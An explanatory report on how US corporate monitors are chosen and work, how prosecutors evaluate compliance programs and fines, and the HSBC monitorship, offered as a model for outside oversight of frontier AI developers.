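# Corporate monitors and compliance-program evaluation as models for overseeing AI developers

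## What a corporate monitor is and how one is appointed

A corporate monitor is an outside person or firm that checks whether a company is following the terms of a settlement, guilty plea or court order. The company pays for the monitor's work, which usually lasts two to five years. Lawyers call the arrangement a monitorship.

Monitors exist because companies that have broken the law tend to settle by promising reforms that outsiders can't observe. Outsiders can read only the policy manual. They can't see who approves payments, what happens to complaints, or whether the people who run a control know what it is for. Dan Ray, a forensic accountant and former FBI agent who has twice worked as a monitor, told the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, that many companies have a manual and the question is whether they use it or leave it as "a nice book sitting on the shelf".

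Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make promises that are just as hard to check. They publish safety frameworks, written policies that state what dangers they test for and what they will do at given levels of risk. Only insiders know whether staff follow the framework in the week before a big release. A White House accord of September 2026 and the FRONTIER Act both call for outside auditors of these companies. Corporate monitors are an older attempt at much the same job and have been in use for about thirty years.

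### Settlements, and three kinds of monitor

A monitor mostly examines the company's compliance program, meaning the policies, staff, controls, training, reporting channels and tests it uses to try to prevent and detect breaches of law or of its own rules. The monitor's authority comes from the document that resolved the case. In a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty and a court convicts it. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company meets set conditions. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors pursue no charges as long as the company meets the conditions, and the parties keep the agreement between themselves rather than filing it with a court. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) settled this usage for the Justice Department because prosecutors,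 defense lawyers and judges had been using the terms loosely.

Deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) were rare until prosecutors indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002. The firm collapsed, eliminating some 20,000 jobs. Prosecutors wanted an option between indicting a company and letting it go. The Daily Journal counted 17 DPAs and NPAs from 1993 through 2003 and 278 in the decade from 2004.

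Corporate monitors work under three different arrangements, though people often call any monitor "court-appointed". The Justice Department's guidance mostly concerns monitors whom a company accepts in a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), non-prosecution agreement (NPA) or plea agreement. Prosecutors choose these monitors from candidates the company proposes, and judges rarely get involved.

A judge can also appoint a monitor directly. In 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to fix e-book prices, and the court then appointed Michael Bromwich, a former Justice Department inspector general, to review Apple's antitrust training. Prosecutors' selection rules do not govern such appointments, so a Department of Justice policy for US Attorney's Office cases excludes court-appointed monitors. In antitrust cases, prosecutors sometimes only recommend a candidate,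 and the court or its Probation Office decides (Assefi, 2025, *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases*).

Regulators and other civil enforcers also require monitors, under various names. Department of Justice principles for civil settlements apply whether the parties call the person a monitor, a trustee or an auditor. The insurer AIG took on an "independent consultant", the lawyer James Cole, after settling with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department in 2004. Cole was not court-appointed, although the settlement took the form of a court order. In 2013, ruling on a reporter's request to see his reports, a federal appeals court held that the consultant "had no relationship with the court", which had neither selected nor supervised him.

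### Choosing the monitor

The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which prosecutes much of the country's foreign bribery, corporate fraud and money laundering, follows rules for selecting monitors that its then head, Matthew Galeotti, reissued on 12 May 2025. In *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, Galeotti (2025) tells prosecutors to ask how much a monitor would add to what a settlement already provides. Every corporate settlement with the division requires company leaders to certify personally at the end, under penalty of law, that the compliance program is effective, so a monitor must add something beyond that certification.

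Prosecutors then weigh four factors. The first is how likely the company is to commit a similar crime again and whether that crime would significantly affect US interests. Galeotti's examples include sanctions evasion, tariff evasion, healthcare fraud and help to drug cartels. The second is whether another government body already supervises the company well enough. If one does, no monitor is needed, though a company that committed its crimes under that regulator's supervision has a weaker case for avoiding one. The third is the state of the company's compliance program and culture at the time of settlement, which prosecutors judge with the help of the department's published evaluation guidance. New leadership and discipline for those involved count in the company's favor, and prosecutors will consider whether consultants the company hired voluntarily make a monitor unnecessary. The fourth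 is how mature the controls are, which depends on whether they have been running long enough to show that they work and whether the company can test and update them without help.

The last two factors give a company a strong reason to spend money on compliance before it signs. They also mean that when prosecutors decide whether an outsider should examine the program, they rely on what they can learn about it without one.

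If prosecutors still want a monitor, they need their supervisors' approval and the agreement of the Assistant Attorney General who heads the division before the search for one can begin. The company then proposes three to five candidates within about 20 business days of signing and says which one it prefers. It also certifies that it will not employ or be affiliated with the monitor for at least two years after the monitorship ends. Each candidate certifies that he or she has not worked for or represented the company in the previous two years and has no interest in it or relationship with its people. Candidates who have clients in other matters before the same prosecutors must tell those clients and either get a waiver or withdraw from the work.

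Prosecutors interview everyone on the slate. They consider each candidate's experience, independence and resources, and how cheaply and unobtrusively the candidate proposes to do the job. If they are not satisfied with the candidates, they can ask for others, and if the company stalls, they can propose their own list. Their choice goes to a standing committee of four officials: the division's second-in-command, the deputy who supervises the relevant section, that section's chief and an ethics official. The committee votes, the Assistant Attorney General records agreement or disagreement, and the Office of the Deputy Attorney General makes the final decision. The parties agree to try to finish the process within 60 business days of signing.

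These layers guard against favoritism inside the government. They do less to limit the influence of the company, which draws up the initial list of candidates. A lawyer who hopes for a second monitorship needs a future company to put him or her on its list, and a reputation for being difficult will not help. Brandon Garrett, a law professor then at the University of Virginia, made a different complaint to the Daily Journal in 2014, that prosecutors "pick from among their own", meaning former prosecutors. He wanted a judge involved in the selection.

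### The monitor at work

The company pays the full cost of the monitorship, and until recently it negotiated the fee with the monitor. Under Galeotti's rules, the settlement must cap hourly rates. The monitor submits a budget for the entire monitorship with the first work plan, including staff numbers and expected hours. Before each phase of review, the monitor submits an updated estimate, which the Criminal Division must approve before work starts. The monitor needs written permission to exceed the approved figure. Costs must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits, and its size and risk. The company, the monitor and the prosecutors must meet at least twice a year, partly to "mitigate against monitor overreach".

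The work plan sets out what the monitor will examine and when. *Building Trust From Day One* (Bloom, 2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends drafting it with the company's input and putting in as much as possible, including data requests, site visits, and dates for drafts and comments. Companies rarely object to questions about how they are organized, but they start to resist when the monitor asks about the original wrongdoing or current whistleblower complaints, because they fear that someone is reopening a case they have just paid to close. The monitor needs some of that history but has no mandate to investigate it for its own sake. Bloom also advises running some tests without warning, so that the company cannot prepare for them.

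Ray describes his daily work on two assignments. He interviewed people from the chairman of the board down to the most junior sales staff to find out whether the compliance message had reached them. He toured plants in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America with up to four accountants and lawyers. When he came across a suspicious transaction, he watched what the company did about it rather than investigating it himself.

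Gibson Dunn's *Compliance Monitors* (2021) includes a sample timetable for a three-year term. The monitor delivers a first report after 180 days. The company then has 60 days to say which recommendations it finds impractical and another 60 to consider adopting the rest. About six months later, the monitor begins a second review, which takes 60 days and ends with a report and the monitor's first certification, a signed statement that the compliance program meets the required standard. A third review follows the next year. On this schedule, the monitor is actively reviewing the company for about 300 of nearly 1,100 days, with long periods of no outside review in between.

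Monitors report to both the government and the company but work for neither. Morford states that a monitor is not the government's agent or the company's lawyer, and that the company may not seek legal advice from the monitor. A monitor should take some findings directly to prosecutors rather than to the company, such as new misconduct that involves senior management, obstruction of justice or a danger to public health or safety.

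A monitor cannot order the company to do anything. The company's directors and officers remain responsible for the compliance program and can reject the monitor's recommendations. When they do, the monitor or the company (or both) should tell the government and give the company's reasons. Prosecutors may take the refusal into account when they decide whether the company has kept its side of the agreement, and they can prosecute if it has not. A further memorandum in 2010 required each agreement to explain the department's role in resolving such disputes. Few disputes seem to reach the department. Bloom advises monitors to show the company a draft and to try every other way of resolving an ordinary disagreement before taking it to the government. Ray also shared his drafts, and says there was "a lot of dialog" over the recommendations. He felt no pressure to soften them, though he called it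 a "fine line". Such negotiation removes factual errors and unworkable ideas, but it also means that the government may never see the monitor's first opinion.

Prosecutors can usually extend the term if the company has not met its obligations by the end of it. They can also end a monitorship early, as they have done for several companies since 2025.

### Why outsiders rarely read the reports

Settlement agreements and court orders often require the parties to keep a monitor's reports confidential. Companies have good reason to want this, because a report that lists weak controls would help anyone suing them, and attorney-client privilege covers neither what they tell a monitor nor what the monitor writes. Ray found that the companies he monitored felt strongly about confidentiality because they feared shareholders' lawyers would read his findings. Such fears have some basis. The Daily Journal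 reports that a federal judge in Texas ordered the former monitor of DePuy Orthopaedics to testify in preparation for the first of more than 6,000 suits over the company's hip implants. Confidentiality arguably helps the monitor too, since people talk more freely when their words will not be used in court.

The AIG case shows the drawback of keeping a monitor's reports confidential. Cole was reviewing transactions at AIG's Financial Products unit, and filing reports, in the years before losses there helped bring on a $182.5 billion government rescue in 2008. AIG paid his law firm about $20 million. Without his reports, the public can't tell whether he missed the danger, warned of it, or had no remit to examine it. Congress obtained the reports, but Sue Reisinger, a reporter who sought them for the public, did not. She won in the trial court and lost on appeal, when the judges held that the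 reports were not judicial records. The argument for access would have been stronger if the court had chosen the monitor, as a court did with Bromwich, whose reports on Apple went onto the public file with some passages blacked out.

When nobody else can read a monitor's reports, the Justice Department has to read them carefully. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2009 that the department had lost twelve reports from seven monitors. Ray seldom heard back about the reports he filed in his first assignment, which began in 2005. By his second, in 2012, officials were commenting on his reports and calling him to Washington to discuss them. This is only one monitor's experience, but it suggests that the department had begun to engage with monitors' reports.

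### Who should get a monitor: 2008 to 2026

Monitors date back to the mid-1990s, according to Mondaq (2008), and for more than a decade individual prosecutors chose and used them without formal guidance. A scandal over the monitor for Zimmer Holdings, a medical-device maker, ended this practice. Chris Christie, then the US Attorney for New Jersey, had picked his former boss, former Attorney General John Ashcroft, whose firm stood to collect up to $52 million in fees. WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008) recounts that the department issued Morford's memorandum on the eve of a congressional hearing at which Ashcroft was due to testify. Morford barred US Attorneys and Assistant Attorneys General from choosing or vetoing a monitor alone, and required the Deputy Attorney General's office to approve every choice. His only guidance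 on whether a company should have a monitor was to weigh the benefits against the cost.

Later memoranda have mostly differed on that second question. During the first Trump administration, Brian Benczkowski, then head of the Criminal Division, said in a speech reported by JD Supra that about one in three corporate settlements over the previous five years had involved a monitor. He was concerned about the burden on companies. The Department of Justice's *Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2018) accordingly told prosecutors to favor a monitor only where there was a demonstrated need and a clear benefit relative to the cost.

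In October 2021, as part of a wider push against corporate crime, Lisa Monaco, Deputy Attorney General under President Biden, said she was "rescinding" earlier guidance to the extent that anyone had read it as disfavoring monitors, the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2021) reported. Her 2022 memorandum ruled out any presumption for or against monitors. *Revised Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Polite, 2023) gave the Criminal Division ten factors for applying this policy, and extended the bar on later employment to three years and to the monitor's whole firm.

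The second Trump administration again moved to limit the use of monitors. When Galeotti announced the 2025 rules, he complained that monitors could be expensive, become adversaries of the companies they watch and "stray from their core mission" (quoted in the Anti-Corruption Report's *Assessing the Criminal Division’s 2025 Take on Compliance Monitors*). *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (Galeotti, 2025), issued the same day, reserved monitors for companies that prosecutors cannot expect to reform "without such heavy-handed intervention". It also limited settlement terms to three years in all but exceedingly rare cases and disclosed a review of every existing monitorship.

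| Memorandum | When to impose a monitor | Candidates | Bar on hiring the monitor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morford, 2008 | Where appropriate, weighing benefit against cost | At least three, where practicable | One year |
| Department of Justice, 2018 | Only with demonstrated need and clear benefit relative to cost | Three | Two years |
| Polite, 2023 | No presumption either way; ten factors | Three | Three years |
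| Galeotti, 2025 | Four factors; benefit must outweigh cost and burden | Three to five | Two years |

Practice has not followed these texts closely. Bloom counts one new monitorship in the Criminal Division's Fraud Section in 2021, five in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024, and one in 2025. The two years with none fell under Monaco's neutral policy, so the drop preceded Galeotti's stricter memorandum. The count covers only that section, and other offices were still imposing monitors, for example on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

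In March 2026 the department adopted one corporate enforcement policy for all its criminal cases. Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that a company can avoid charges if it reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problems. A company that self-reports and cooperates but does not qualify, because prosecutors already knew of the misconduct or because the offense was especially serious, can still get an NPA of under three years with no monitor. New monitors will therefore go mainly to companies that did not report their misconduct or did not cooperate fully. In settlements without a monitor, the government has to rely on its own evaluation of the compliance program and on certifications signed by the executives who run it.

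## How prosecutors judge whether a compliance program works

Prosecutors in the Criminal Division judge a company's compliance program with a long list of questions that the division first published in 2017. The current text is the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues (2024), in *Key Insights from DOJ’s September 2024 Update*, count as the fifth version. The guidance remained in use after the change of administration. Cleary Gottlieb's *Significant Developments to DOJ Enforcement Priorities* says the department still stresses it under its new white-collar plan, and Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, were still advising clients from the 2024 text this March. On 3 December 2026 the department added a memorandum on companies that develop or use AI.

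Prosecutors assess the program as it was when the crime happened and as it is when they decide what to do about it. A company can do badly on the first assessment and well on the second if it has rebuilt the program in between. Both times, prosecutors ask three questions from the Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for its lawyers. Is the program well designed? Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and authority? Does it work in practice? Each includes dozens of narrower questions, and none has a set weight.

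### Design

Prosecutors start with the company's risks, asking how it makes money, where in that business a crime is most likely, and how the company worked that out. Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, for example, a company whose salespeople can set prices needs controls against price-fixing, and one whose salespeople can describe the product in their own words needs controls against fraud. Prosecutors also ask whether the company devotes most of its compliance effort to its largest risks, whether it reviews those risks using live operating data or occasional snapshots, and whether it has learned from its competitors' scandals as well as its own. They may credit a program that concentrates on high-risk transactions even if it failed to prevent a violation.

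Prosecutors then look at policies and training. They ask whether employees can search the policies, whether staff abroad can read them, and whether the company tracks which ones people look up. They also ask whether the managers who approve payments can recognize misconduct and know when to report a concern to their superiors. A company that trains its staff should be able to say whether they learned anything, what it did about those who failed the test, and whether the training changed how anyone works.

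Prosecutors look separately at outside agents, consultants and distributors because companies often use them to hide bribes. They check whether the company had a business reason to hire the agent, whether the contract describes the work, whether the agent did it, and whether the fee matches the going rate. Many companies reserve the right in the contract to inspect an agent's books, so prosecutors also ask whether the company has ever done so.

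The Department of Justice regards reporting channels as strong evidence of whether a company can detect misconduct. Prosecutors ask whether employees can report anonymously and, if not, why not. They also ask whether anyone has used the hotline. An unused hotline could mean that nothing is wrong or that employees are afraid to call. Prosecutors then ask whether the company checks that employees know about the hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it has ever followed a report from start to finish.

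The 2024 revision gave that fear more attention. Prosecutors now ask whether the company has a policy against retaliation, whether it teaches employees about government whistleblower programs as well as its own hotline, and whether someone who took part in misconduct but reported it internally is treated differently from those who kept quiet. They also look for practices that discourage reporting. Nicole Argentieri, who then led the Criminal Division, explained the additions in a speech covered by Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. The department had begun paying for tips less than two months earlier and had already heard from more than 100 people. *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026) reports that the department's new Fraud Division will also have a whistleblower program. These programs give prosecutors some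 information that the company did not select.

### Resources and authority

To answer the second question, prosecutors try to distinguish a working program from what the Justice Manual calls a "paper program", one that exists in documents but that nobody properly staffs, reviews or revises.

Much of this depends on the standing of the compliance staff. Prosecutors compare their pay, rank and access to decision-makers with those of other departments. They ask whether the head of compliance reports to the board, how often the two meet, and whether senior executives sit in. They look at turnover among compliance staff and at any funding requests that management refused. They also ask whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected. A company that has signed thousands of contracts and can't name one that compliance staff changed will struggle to show that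 they have any power.

Compliance staff also need access to data. They can't check sales if they have to ask the sales department for its records and wait a month. Prosecutors ask what delays the staff's access and what the company is doing about it. They also ask whether the company spends far more on technology for finding customers than for finding wrongdoing.

Prosecutors ask for figures on pay and discipline. They ask what share of executives' pay depends on ethical conduct, and how much pay the company canceled or took back from executives later found to have done wrong. They ask how long hotline investigations take on average, and whether similar complaints are upheld at very different rates in different countries. They also ask whether the company disciplines senior and junior managers consistently across its offices, and whether staff can meet their sales targets without breaking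 the law. That last question is more about the business than about the compliance department.

### Evidence that the program works

The department accepts that no program can prevent every crime by employees, so a crime does not prove that the program failed. If the program caught the misconduct in time for the company to fix and report it, prosecutors should treat that as a strong sign that the program was working. They also look for other misconduct that the program has prevented or caught.

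Prosecutors then ask which controls the company has tested, how it chooses what to audit, how often it audits its riskiest areas, and what managers and directors did with the results. They also ask whether any audit should have caught the crime under investigation, whether that audit took place, and what it found.

The company must also produce a root-cause analysis that explains why the misconduct happened, not only who was responsible. The analysis covers which controls failed, where the money came from (such as a purchase order, an expense claim or a discount), and whether an earlier audit or complaint had pointed to the problem and, if so, why nobody acted on it. Prosecutors compare the analysis with the fixes the company made, and they check whether it disciplined the supervisors as well as the people who broke the law. They also ask whether the company can retrieve business messages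 from employees' own phones, including from apps that delete them, because an investigation may never find the cause without those messages.

An invented company shows why testing matters. Northgate Pumps sells industrial equipment abroad through local agents. All 3,000 employees have taken a course on bribery, and the company has a dated certificate for each. Its policy requires a finance manager to approve any agent payment above $10,000, but nobody has ever tested this control. Years ago, to stop complaints about late payment, someone set the software to release any invoice that had waited 48 hours for approval.

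An auditor could discover this within a week by submitting 40 dummy invoices and counting how many the system pays before a manager has looked at them. If it pays 26, the control fails about two times in three. The training records don't show this failure, even though they are complete and accurate. Northgate would do well on most of the design questions, since it has a respectable budget and a senior head of compliance. It would do badly only when a prosecutor asked what happened the last time somebody tried to get a bad payment through.

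### Questions about AI

The 2024 revision also added questions about AI, mainly about how companies use it. Prosecutors ask how a company assesses AI's effect on its ability to obey criminal law, who is accountable for its use, and what controls limit it to its intended purpose. They also ask what standard of human decision-making the company compares AI against, and how quickly the company can find and reverse AI decisions that conflict with its values.

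The December 2026 memorandum also covers developers. The Department of Justice (2026) announced that prosecutors will use it for companies that "develop, deploy, or use" what the department now calls Super Intelligence. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, urged companies to limit AI agents' authority, monitor their effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memorandum tells companies to be ready to explain what their AI may do, which tools they use to track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. Technical permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not establish that a program is effective. Someone has to check whether a model follows its instructions, as with Northgate's approval rule.

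The memorandum creates no new legal duties and requires no particular testing method, and the department says it will not act as a general regulator of AI. Unplanned behavior by an AI system does not in itself make the company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for people who willfully took part in a crime or deliberately ignored it. A developer whose model does something dangerous but not criminal might therefore never have to answer these questions, even if its controls are poor.

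### What the judgment changes

Prosecutors' judgment of a compliance program affects whether they bring charges at all, since fixing the problem is one of the conditions for avoiding charges under the department-wide enforcement policy of 10 March 2026. The policy covers all corporate crime except antitrust. According to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026), it replaced separate policies that the department's offices had adopted since 2022, including one that federal prosecutors in Manhattan had issued only weeks before. Fixing the problem still requires a root-cause analysis, an effective program based on the company's risks, discipline for those responsible and proper record-keeping, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains.

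Under the Criminal Division's 2025 policy, only the head of that division could approve a settlement. Now the head of whichever division has the case, the local US Attorney, or both can approve one in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office. Having one written policy should make outcomes more consistent, but many more people will decide what counts as an effective compliance program. Small companies are among the first to benefit from the policy. Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reported that in July 2026 Campus Eye Management, a New Jersey optometry practice, became the first healthcare company to avoid charges under it.

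Other considerations can outweigh a good program. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that in October 2026 the department told prosecutors in its new Fraud Division that they "must place great weight" on whether a case involves government programs, national security or immigration offenses. The division is also to have a section that checks whether companies keep the terms of their settlements, which a monitor might otherwise do.

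If a case ends in a conviction or a settlement with a fine, the program can change the amount. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) sets out the minimum for an effective program in section 8B2.1:

- The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
- The board knows the program and oversees it, a senior executive has overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources and direct access to the board.
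- The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
- It trains directors, managers and employees.
- It monitors and audits for crime, evaluates the program periodically, and gives employees a way to report without fear of retaliation.
- It uses incentives and discipline to enforce the program.
- After a crime, it responds and takes steps to prevent another.

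The company must also reassess its risks periodically and adjust all of this to fit.

The fine calculation starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three figures: an amount from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the crime, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. In the 2025 manual, the table ran from $8,500 to $150 million. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revised those amounts for inflation, effective 1 November 2026.

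A culpability score then determines the multiplier applied to the base fine. Every company starts with five points. A company gains up to five more if senior people took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it, or if managers across the company tolerated it, with more points for larger companies. Repeat offenses, breaches of court orders and obstruction of justice also add points. Having an effective compliance program at the time of the crime takes off three points. Prompt self-reporting with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility takes off five. Cooperation and acceptance without self-reporting take off two, and acceptance alone takes off one.

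Law Insider's *Culpability Score*, a collection of clauses from legal agreements, includes a calculation from a real case. The company had a base fine of $208 million. It started with five points, gained four because it had at least 1,000 employees and senior people were involved, and lost two for cooperation and acceptance of responsibility. With a score of seven, the fine range is 1.4 to 2.8 times the base fine. The other two rows below rework the same case with credit for an effective program.

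| Version of the case | Points | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated in the agreement | 5 + 4 − 2 | 7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | $291.2 million to $582.4 million |
| With credit for an effective program | 5 + 4 − 2 − 3 | 4 | 0.8 to 1.6 | $166.4 million to $332.8 million |
| With that credit and a prompt self-report | 5 + 4 − 5 − 3 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | $41.6 million to $83.2 million |

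On paper, the program credit alone saves at least $124.8 million. But this company could hardly have claimed it alone, because a company normally loses the credit when senior people are involved in the crime. The exception has four conditions: the people who run the program report directly to the board, the program caught the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the program was involved. A company that meets all four will usually have earned the five points for self-reporting too, so the realistic choice was between the first row and the last. A company also loses the program credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the crime. The Guidelines thus give their largest discounts to companies whose programs catch crimes and that then report them.

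Testing can also help a company avoid a monitor, because prosecutors consider whether it has tested its repairs and shown that they would prevent or detect similar misconduct. Executives sign a certification at the end of a settlement, and its value depends on what they know about the program. Northgate's chief executive could sign in good faith based on 3,000 training certificates, without knowing about the 48-hour setting.

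In Britain, a good program can defeat a charge. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, revised its guidance on evaluating compliance programs in November 2025. Its prosecutors consider the program when they decide whether to charge a company, whether to offer a deferred prosecution agreement and on what terms, and whether the company has a defense. A company accused of failing to prevent bribery can escape conviction by proving that it had adequate procedures. Since September 2025, a large company accused of failing to prevent fraud can do so by proving that it had reasonable procedures. American companies have no equivalent general defense, so they depend more on the prosecutor's discretion.

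### The compliance trap

Prosecutors usually examine a compliance program after it has failed to prevent a crime. They see few programs that succeeded, so they have little to compare it with, and the gap that allowed the crime tends to look obvious in hindsight. The Department of Justice admits that judging how well a program was working at the time of the crime is among the hardest parts of the job, especially if the misconduct went unnoticed for a while. The department's guidance sets no pass mark, so two prosecutors can both follow it and reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

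Test results from before the crime would make it easier for prosecutors to judge a program, but *Testing Compliance* (2020), by the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell, argues that companies have good reason not to produce them. Garrett and Mitchell called this problem the compliance trap. A company that tests its program seriously may find that it doesn't work, and prosecutors, regulators and people suing the company can then use the finding against it. Counting training sessions is safer because the count almost always looks good.

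Suppose Northgate runs the test with 40 invoices. It now has a dated record that its main control against bribery fails most of the time. If it takes three months to change the software and an agent passes on a bribe in the second month, a prosecutor can show that managers knew about the gap. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, people are willfully ignorant of a crime if they know of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but do not investigate. A failed test followed by suspicious payments could well count as such circumstances, and a finding of willful ignorance could then both raise the company's culpability score and disqualify it from program credit. If Northgate had never run the test, its managers could truthfully say that they did not know about the gap.

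Garrett and Mitchell propose that enforcers reward testing by giving credit for programs that companies have shown to work, rather than for the amount of compliance activity. They also propose that companies that test in good faith have some protection from being penalized for bad results.

American policy already partly rewards companies for testing their controls. The Guidelines require auditing and periodic evaluation, and prosecutors ask about control tests. But a company benefits only if someone later investigates it, which most companies don't expect, while a bad test result creates a legal risk immediately. Protection for test results is harder to design. If the results could never be used against a company, managers could find a dangerous fault, leave it alone and keep the evidence out of court. A workable version would probably have to protect a result only while the company was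 repairing the fault, and leave the underlying payments open to investigation.

The department rejects a fixed checklist because companies differ too much in size, industry and risk. A checklist would supply the missing pass mark and show companies where they stood, but companies would buy whatever was on it. Northgate already has the policy, the training records and the head of compliance, so it would pass most checklists.

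That objection is strong against requiring a list of documents, but weaker against requiring a test result. If Northgate had to show that its payment control stopped 95 percent of dummy invoices, printing more certificates would not help. It could still tune the software to catch the kind of invoice the testers always sent, so someone outside the company would have to choose the invoices and keep changing them.

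## Banks: HSBC and Standard Chartered

HSBC and Standard Chartered, both based in London, took on monitors within three months of each other in 2012. HSBC's monitor spent five years reviewing the bank's operations in more than 60 countries and territories, and his reports are still secret. Standard Chartered's monitor tested a piece of software at one branch in New York, and the bank had to pay $300 million as a result.

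### HSBC's settlement and its monitor

From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American bank gave Mexico its lowest rating for money-laundering risk. The bank failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the American bank. From the mid-1990s to 2006, HSBC also passed about $660 million through American banks in breach of US sanctions on Iran, Sudan and other countries. Staff abroad deleted customers' names from payment messages or added notes such as "do not mention our name in NY". HSBC admitted all this in December 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*.

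HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid another $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors filed four felony charges along with a five-year deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), in which the bank promised to strengthen its controls. It had already agreed to repair its anti-money-laundering program in 2003 and again in 2010, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) in *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*.

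The monitor was Michael Cherkasky, a former New York prosecutor. Judge John Gleeson, who had the case in Brooklyn, wrote in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (Gleeson, 2016) that the parties had chosen their own monitor, though ICIJ calls Cherkasky court-appointed. Cherkasky had to evaluate the bank's controls against money laundering and sanctions breaches, and check that it carried out the reforms it had promised. HSBC agreed to give him access to any records, premises and employees he reasonably asked for. The Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had their own cases against the bank and gave him a similar role, so his reports went to them as well as to HSBC and the Justice Department.

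The HSBC monitor's first annual follow-up report, from January 2015, is the only report that judges have publicly disagreed about. It runs to more than 1,000 pages and includes separate reviews of six countries, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026). The monitor's team interviewed over 300 people for the American review alone.

### What the public summaries disclosed

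Gleeson ordered prosecutors to file quarterly progress reports, and these short summaries are most of what the public has seen. In April 2014 prosecutors reported that Cherkasky had found unreliable customer data, poor sharing of that data between HSBC's affiliates, and weak systems for monitoring transactions. He recommended letting the pay committee cancel top executives' entire bonuses if the executives failed to develop an effective compliance program.

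A year later he found progress, but said it was too slow in corporate culture and compliance technology. Some senior managers had pushed back against unfavorable findings by the bank's own auditors and compliance testers, and as a result one final audit report was more favorable to the business than it should have been. The summary, quoted in International Business Times' *Judge Orders HSBC To Share Secret Report On Legal Compliance*, described "combativeness, overblown complaints about factual inaccuracy and a basic lack of cooperativeness". HSBC's leaders moved to reassign those responsible and cut their bonuses, and the chief executive told senior staff to respect the auditors' independence. A monitor can't check everything and has to rely on internal audits, so managers who soften an audit also weaken the monitor's evidence.

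The later summaries were also critical. ICIJ reports that the 2016 summary mentioned "instances of potential financial crime" and questioned whether HSBC was meeting all the terms of the DPA. According to BuzzFeed News, prosecutors told the court in March 2017, nine months before the agreement ended, that the bank's problems were "systemic".

### The FinCEN Files

More came out in 2020, when BuzzFeed News, ICIJ and about a hundred other news organizations published the FinCEN Files, which were based on leaked suspicious activity reports. Banks send these confidential reports to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction looks as if it might involve crime.

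The leak included 73 reports that HSBC filed between 2012 and 2017. Many concerned its highly profitable Hong Kong branch. HSBC's American staff reported 16 shell companies that had moved nearly $1.5 billion through that branch, but could not supply basic facts about them. One of the companies, Trade Leader, had moved more than half a billion dollars. When the American staff asked who owned it, the Hong Kong branch replied "none available". The American staff also filed at least three reports on WCM777, a company running a Ponzi scheme. The Hong Kong branch kept the company's accounts open and let it withdraw more than $7 million after the SEC had obtained an order to freeze its assets.

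These reports are a tiny, unrepresentative fraction of the tens of thousands that HSBC files each year. A suspicious activity report does not prove a crime, and filing one means that somebody at the bank noticed the problem. The more damaging evidence is that branches then withheld information and suspicious accounts stayed open. That fits Cherkasky's 2014 complaint that HSBC's affiliates did not share customer data properly.

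People familiar with the monitor's work, most of them speaking anonymously, also told BuzzFeed News that HSBC in Switzerland refused to let the team "dig around" in customers' accounts, and the team had to ask the British regulator to intervene. In Sri Lanka, they said, the team had to promise not to look at politicians' accounts, and then could not get visas. In Hong Kong, employees due for an interview were often called away at the last moment, and in Beijing, officers who would not give their names questioned a team member at his hotel, according to these sources. Cherkasky did not answer detailed questions about these claims. The Justice Department has since told a court that monitors at global banks need foreign regulators' approval to review operations abroad, which makes it plausible that the team had trouble getting access, even if the individual stories are hard to check.

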